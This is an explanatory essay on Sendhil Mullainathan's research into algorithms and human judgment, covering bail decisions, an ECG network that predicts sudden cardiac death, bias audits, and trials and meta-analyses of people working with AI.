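Judges see things that a typical risk tool does not use, including the defendant's face. In a 2024 paper that Simison describes, Ludwig and Mullainathan used AI to predict judges' rulings from booking photographs in North Carolina. People who looked well groomed, or who had wider or rounder faces, were more likely to go free before trial. Mullainathan called this "a connection that no one noticed," not even public defenders or the judges.

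An algorithm that reads pixels produces a number, so a person has to describe the pattern behind it. Here ordinary words were enough, and a defense lawyer could act on them by helping a client look well groomed. Grooming might also be a sign of something real, such as a steady job. It is harder to think of anything a round face would indicate about the risk of missing court. If it indicates nothing, then judges are using some of their private information badly, as in the second of the two extremes. But a link between faces and rulings does not by itself show that the face caused the ruling.

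The electrocardiogram research went further, because it found a pattern that was new to medicine as well as to the people making the decisions. Obermeyer, Mullainathan and three co-authors published it in *Nature* on June 24, 2026, according to Patient Care Online (2026). Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 people a year in the United States. An implanted defibrillator can stop many of the heart rhythms that cause it, but doctors are poor at choosing who should have one. They rely on an ultrasound measure of how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. Many people who die never had the test or had a normal result, and most defibrillators that doctors implant because of it never fire.

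Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports that, to look for a better sign, the researchers matched more than 440,000 electrocardiograms, from about 180,000 patients in Sweden, to death certificates. They then trained a standard type of neural network to predict sudden cardiac death from a ten-second recording. The network put about 2.2 percent of patients in a high-risk group. The annual rate of sudden cardiac death was 7 percent in that group, compared with 4.6 percent among patients the ultrasound test flagged. The ultrasound test had missed more than 86 percent of the network's high-risk group. The results held up on data from the United States and Taiwan.

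To learn what the network was responding to, the team built a second one that draws electrocardiograms. It took a real recording from a low-risk patient and altered it step by step until the first network rated it high-risk. Cardiologists could then compare the two versions to see what had changed. Most of the changes were familiar to them, but one, a slight slurring of the wave in one of the leads, was not in the medical literature. Heart scans of some high-risk patients showed faint scarring that could explain it, though Obermeyer says biopsies still have to confirm the link.

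This comes closer than anything else in Mullainathan's research to the AI he called for in Wisconsin. Cardiologists have read electrocardiograms for a century, and because of the second network they now have something new to look for, which they can do without a computer. The first network could have kept issuing warnings without cardiologists learning anything from it, and a hospital could still choose to use it that way.

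No one has yet shown that the network has helped a patient. Even in the high-risk group, only 7 of every 100 people die of sudden cardiac death in a given year, so a warning is a weak reason to operate. Selective labels are also a problem in medicine, because a defibrillator that works keeps its owner out of the death records. Any comparison with patients whom doctors already treat has to allow for that. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist at Cedars-Sinai who was not on the team, told Scientific American that much more research was needed before doctors used the findings to choose who gets a defibrillator. Patient Care Online called for randomized trials. It is also unclear how much of the network's accuracy comes from the slurring, and a cardiologist who has learned to spot it may still do much worse than the network.

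Mullainathan and Rambachan build a general theory of science on work like this. Scientists test their ideas in public, with data and statistics, but they get the ideas "off screen," through hunches about what might be worth testing. Mullainathan and Rambachan expect algorithms to bring that part of the work into the open. They think this will matter most in what they call the patchwork sciences, such as medicine, economics and psychology. Mullainathan told Simison that algorithms can find "implausible connections" because they can do work that is too large in scale and too tedious for people.

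The *Comment on "Science in the Age of Algorithms"*, published in the same volume, cites a more modest idea from Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, who model discovery as a "prioritized search." On that view, researchers use an algorithm mostly to decide where to look first. That view fits what the heart research can do at present. "You don't have to believe the AI at all," Obermeyer said, because doctors can use it just to decide who should have more tests.

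### Bias in algorithms and in people

In an earlier project in 2019, Mullainathan, Obermeyer and their colleagues audited software that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted cost to estimate how much care they needed. But cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. If two patients are equally sick, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other costs $6,000 because they struggle to get appointments, the software will rate the second as healthier. The audit found that this put Black patients at a disadvantage, because the health system spent less on them than on white patients who were just as sick.

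The mistake resembles the smart pantry's, which treated what its owner ate as what its owner wanted. It also complicates an argument Mullainathan made while he was at Chicago. In Chicago Booth's *Sendhil Mullainathan Says AI Can Counter Human Biases*, he said that people add their own biases to whatever is in the data, whereas algorithms "tend not to add their own biases." In the health-care case, the bias came from somebody's decision to predict spending, even if the spending records were accurate.

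He would probably accept this, because it supports his larger argument that bias in an algorithm is easier to find and fix than bias in a person. An auditor can run thousands of cases through an algorithm, see which group it disadvantages, and have the builder change what it predicts. Finding and fixing bias in people is slow and often fails. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés they sent to employers got 50 percent more callbacks with white-sounding names than with Black-sounding names. The finding became famous, yet Ludwig and Mullainathan say that little had changed almost two decades later.

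Fixing an algorithm can mean giving it information that the law requires people to ignore. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. An algorithm without data on race has to treat every past arrest as equally strong evidence of risk. If it is given defendants' race, it may learn that an arrest is weaker evidence of risk for minority defendants and correct for the false arrests.

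But people first have to agree on what counts as fair, and a theorem that Mullainathan helped prove in 2016 makes this harder. Suppose a tool labels each defendant high-risk or low-risk. In every group, 60 percent of those labeled high-risk miss court and 10 percent of those labeled low-risk do, so a label means the same thing for everybody. In the invented example below, the two groups differ only in how many people miss court overall.

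| Per 100 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss court | 40 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk | 60 | 20 |
| Would appear, but rated high-risk | 24 of 60 | 8 of 80 |

Among people who would have come back to court, the tool wrongly rates 40 percent of Group A as high-risk but only 10 percent of Group B. If the groups really differ in this way, no method short of perfect prediction can give scores the same meaning for both groups and also make these error rates equal. This applies to judges as well as software. An audit can measure both kinds of unfairness, but somebody still has to choose which one to accept.

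The argument also depends on auditors getting access to the algorithms. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge this condition ("given access to them"), and many of the algorithms that courts use are secret. In the Chicago interview, Mullainathan predicted that within ten years builders would know enough about bias to prevent it, and that only their intentions would matter. He called what would remain a "sociological problem," which may be harder to solve than a technical one.

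New York City's bail tool shows that developers who want to reduce a racial gap in an algorithm's recommendations can do so. The city began using the tool, which the UChicago Crime Lab helped build, in November 2019. When researchers ran the previous tool on recent cases, it recommended release for 32 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants. The new tool recommended release for 83.9 percent and 83.5 percent. Much of the overall rise reflects where the city set the threshold for release, but the racial gap in the recommendations also nearly disappeared. Judges made the actual decisions, and the release rate was three percentage points higher for white defendants. That gap could reflect bias or information that the judges had and the tool lacked, and nobody can tell which from release rates alone.

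## Trials of people working with algorithms

Trials can show whether people decide better with an algorithm's help, which the bail simulation could not. They can compare a person using an algorithm with the same person working alone, to test whether the algorithm helps, and with the algorithm working alone, to test whether the person adds anything. Mullainathan's case for augmentation always depends on people doing better with the algorithm than without it. Where automation is a real alternative, the case also depends on their doing better than the algorithm alone.

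### Customer service and police training

Mullainathan's favorite example comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. A tool built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, suggested replies that the agents could edit or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. The gain was 36 percent for the least skilled fifth, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

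The company had few trainers, so agents got the tool at different times, mostly in the fall and winter of 2020–21. Managers decided who went first, so the order was not random. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's change in output with the change among agents who did not yet have the tool. This accounts for managers picking better agents, but not for their picking agents who were already improving. The company had also run a small randomized pilot with about 50 workers, with similar results. But the researchers had no records identifying the pilot's control group, so they had to compare the treated agents with everyone else, which loses most of the benefit of randomizing.

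The tool sometimes crashed, for a few minutes to a few hours. If agents had only been copying its suggestions, their chats should have gone back to the old length during a crash. Agents who had used the tool for only a month did slow down to nearly their old speed, but those who had used it for three months or more still finished faster than they had before they got it. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start kept this gain. Crashes were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and customers who wrote in during one may have had easier problems. Still, this is roughly what we would expect if people were learning from the tool.

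They mostly learned what their best colleagues already did, because the developers had given top agents' chats extra weight when training the tool. By the standard of the Wisconsin lecture, this was unambitious AI, built to reproduce good human work, but it still helped people. The top agents followed more of its suggestions over time, even though their chats got slightly worse. This could make later versions of the tool worse too, because they learn from those chats.

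A more recent study, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did assign the tool at random. The researchers worked with the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave some of its customer service agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Those agents worked faster and got better ratings, but their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Weaker agents again gained the most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant interrupted these agents' routines for handling several chats at once, because top agents who used it spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. They do not think these agents trusted the assistant too much, since they used it less than others did.

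Neither study compared the agents with software that answered customers on its own. At Alibaba, the agents handled only cases that a chatbot had already failed to resolve. That experiment seems to date from around the start of 2024, and a current model might leave agents much less to do.

The other success that Ludwig and colleagues cite is a randomized trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers. Oeindrila Dube, Sandy Jo MacArthur and Anuj Shah trained officers to notice errors in their own thinking. The training cut both officers' use of non-lethal force and their discretionary arrests for minor offenses by 23 percent, and it narrowed the racial gap in those arrests. A "force simulator" put officers in ambiguous situations and gave them feedback, but it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from an algorithm, because the trial tested the whole program together and Ludwig and colleagues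 call it only "semi-automated." The trial could not compare the officers with an algorithm alone, because they used the software only for practice and made the real decisions themselves. Their improvement carried over into work they did without the software, which is better evidence of learning than the call-center crashes provide.

### Judges and radiologists

The record is much worse when experts get a prediction and have to decide what to do with it. Ludwig and Mullainathan had left open how many judges are right to override an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the share in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation before deciding on bail. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, though the study was not a trial. The outcome was misconduct, meaning a released defendant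 missed court or was arrested again.

For each judge, Angelova and colleagues estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen which defendants to release, keeping the share released the same. Because the share is fixed, a judge does not count as mistaken just for being more lenient than the algorithm. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and there is no record of how they would have behaved on release, a problem known as selective labels. The researchers estimated their misconduct by extrapolating from the records of judges who released more people.

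Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges chose their overrides no better than chance. The study did not compare these judges with judges who saw no score, so the advice may have helped even those who used it badly.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they used private information differently. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. The worse judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after another defendant who had been released before trial was arrested for a serious violent crime. So private information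 can be as valuable as Mullainathan says, but in this city about one judge in ten used it well enough to beat the algorithm.

Radiologists did no better in a randomized experiment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions, in random order: the image alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers scored each diagnosis by how closely it agreed with the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists.

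The radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history but, on average, not when they had the AI's predictions, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them. They moved their estimates toward the AI's, which improved their diagnoses when its predictions were confident and made them worse when its predictions were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a hospital should give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Their AI system dates from 2019. A current one would presumably outperform more of the radiologists, which makes it more important that they learn to use it.

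### The average across experiments

These cases fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them on AI that predicts or classifies. It measured differences in performance in standard deviations to combine tests of accuracy, speed and quality. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

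Results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. With photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. They hoped that generative AI, which produces text and images, would do better, because in experiments where people created something, people and AI together had done slightly better than either alone, though the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

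That hope has not been met so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure looks worse than the earlier one, but the margins of error overlap. It also rests on only 171 comparisons, because most experimenters did not test the AI by itself.

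AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and the authors checked only small samples, so some entries are probably wrong. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so the models tested are behind those of late 2026. Better models could help people more. But if pairs still lose most when the AI is better than the person, better models will also make it harder for the pair to beat the AI alone.

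### Why combinations fail

One cause is that people count the same evidence twice. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10 percent of patients have a disease, and that a certain shadow on an X-ray is four times as common in patients who have it. A doctor who sees the shadow should put the chance of disease at 31 percent. Software that bases its estimate on the same shadow will also report 31 percent, which gives the doctor no new information. But a doctor who treats the report as a second, independent clue will estimate 64 percent and may treat someone who is probably healthy. If the software had instead found an equally strong sign in a blood test the doctor hadn't seen, 64 percent would be correct.

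Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made a version of it, and that they also gave the AI too little weight overall. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a model around it. Write v(H) for the losses a person avoids by making the best use of their own information, and v(A, H) for the losses they would avoid by making the best use of their own information and the AI's together. The AI then adds

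v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

and the person gains that amount minus a penalty for using the advice badly. In another invented example, a doctor alone avoids 60 errors per 1,000 patients, the AI alone avoids 65, and perfect use of both would avoid 70. The AI therefore has 10 to add.

| Errors from misusing the AI | Errors avoided by doctor with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67 | Beats the doctor and the AI |
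| 8 | 62 | Beats only the doctor |
| 15 | 55 | Beats neither |

The middle row matches the average experiment in both meta-analyses. How much the AI can add depends on overlap, the share of its information that the person already has. When overlap is low, even a person who double-counts benefits from the AI's advice. At moderate overlap, a weak AI worsens the person's performance and a stronger one improves it. When overlap is high, giving the person the AI's advice is never the best option, and the best option switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

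In all three cases, if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually does better than a person using it. Roughly, this is because people have fewer of the AI's errors left to catch but keep misusing its advice.

This is a serious problem for Mullainathan wherever everyone agrees on what a good decision is. Amin and colleagues assume such agreement, because in their model a person contributes only information about the facts, such as whether a patient is sick. The job applicant's wish to live near an aging parent is different because it determines which choices would be mistakes.

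People also misjudge where an AI is reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked again. They used 18,972 responses to build a statistical model of how people generalize. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked players swapping positions on a soccer team in one puzzle but failed on a nearly identical one, although people reasonably assume that a system that can solve one can solve the other.

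The researchers then scored eight language models on how well they matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more than 50 percent likely to be right. If users needed 99 percent confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, though the scores were close. Its successes had led people to expect too much of it. This supports Mullainathan's complaint about benchmarks, because a model can answer more questions correctly and still do worse on the ones people choose to give it. But the study was a survey, not a trial of people working with AI, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so people have less to misjudge, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to anticipate.

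### Taking the judgment about trust away from people

If people are bad at deciding when to trust an AI, a designer can build a system that doesn't require them to decide. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people who played a game about fighting a forest fire. At each step, an AI agent hid the burning squares it rated too far below the best, and the player chose one of the rest to put out. The researchers randomly varied how many squares the AI hid.

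At the best setting, players scored about 30 percent higher than people playing without help and 2.3 percent higher than the AI playing alone. So a person and an AI together can do better than either alone, even when the AI is much better than the person. But the authors call the game a "toy," and a 2.3 percent gain might not cover the cost of the person's time.

The result is also awkward for Mullainathan, because the players did well with very little freedom, and an AI that leaves people so little choice is far from a thought partner. On a scale from 0 (the AI decides) to 1 (the person chooses freely), the settings that beat the AI were around 0.1.

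Another approach is to divide the work between people and algorithms. Rambachan estimated from New York bail records that the best results would come from letting the algorithm decide the kinds of cases that judges tend to get wrong and leaving the rest to judges. According to a profile by Michael Blanding, this would beat both the current system and the algorithm alone. This is an estimate, not a trial result, and Rambachan admits that judges with 20 years on the bench do not like hearing it from a data scientist. The radiology experiment and the 2026 meta-analysis also support dividing the work. In the meta-analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation, since experimenters who divide up a task may also design it better in other ways.

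Dividing cases between people and algorithms means automating some of them. If this is the best way to combine the two, a court or hospital that wants the most accurate decisions can't simply choose augmentation over automation. It has to choose between them case by case, and the algorithm's share of cases will probably grow as the algorithm improves.

### Tools built to predict and tools built to help

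Judging by his writing, Mullainathan would probably reply that most of these trials tested the wrong tools. Ludwig and colleagues complain that developers usually design algorithms to predict as accurately as possible. An aid that gives a judge one number doesn't show the judge when their own information is better than the algorithm's. The researchers want algorithms that help people learn this, which they say will take large advances in how people and algorithms communicate.

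Mullainathan's reply fits the risk scores and the X-ray software well, since both gave experts a prediction and left them to work out how much to rely on it. It also fits the successes, because the call-center tool and the police simulator were built to help people do their jobs. It explains less about the 2026 meta-analysis, where human-AI pairs still fell short even though people can question a generative system and ask for its reasons. That analysis does offer him some support, because people gained more over working alone when the AI explained itself, which had made no clear difference in the earlier analysis. But a general-purpose chatbot isn't designed to teach its users when to overrule it, so he could say that these experiments didn't test his idea either.

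To keep saying that, he will eventually have to build the other kind of tool and test it. The mathematics homework project in India is his most direct attempt. "Teachers don't understand what students don't understand," Rambachan told Simison. As of December 2025, the AI analysis was still to come, and Simison reported no results.

The project will face the problem of overlap, because teachers already see their students' homework. A diagnosis that repeats what a teacher has noticed adds nothing, and a teacher who takes it as independent confirmation may become too sure of a wrong guess. The project will work only if Rambachan is right about how much teachers miss. A good trial would give the diagnoses to randomly chosen teachers and then test what both their students and other teachers' students had learned. It should also include students taught by the software alone, because by late 2026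 a school could seriously consider that option.
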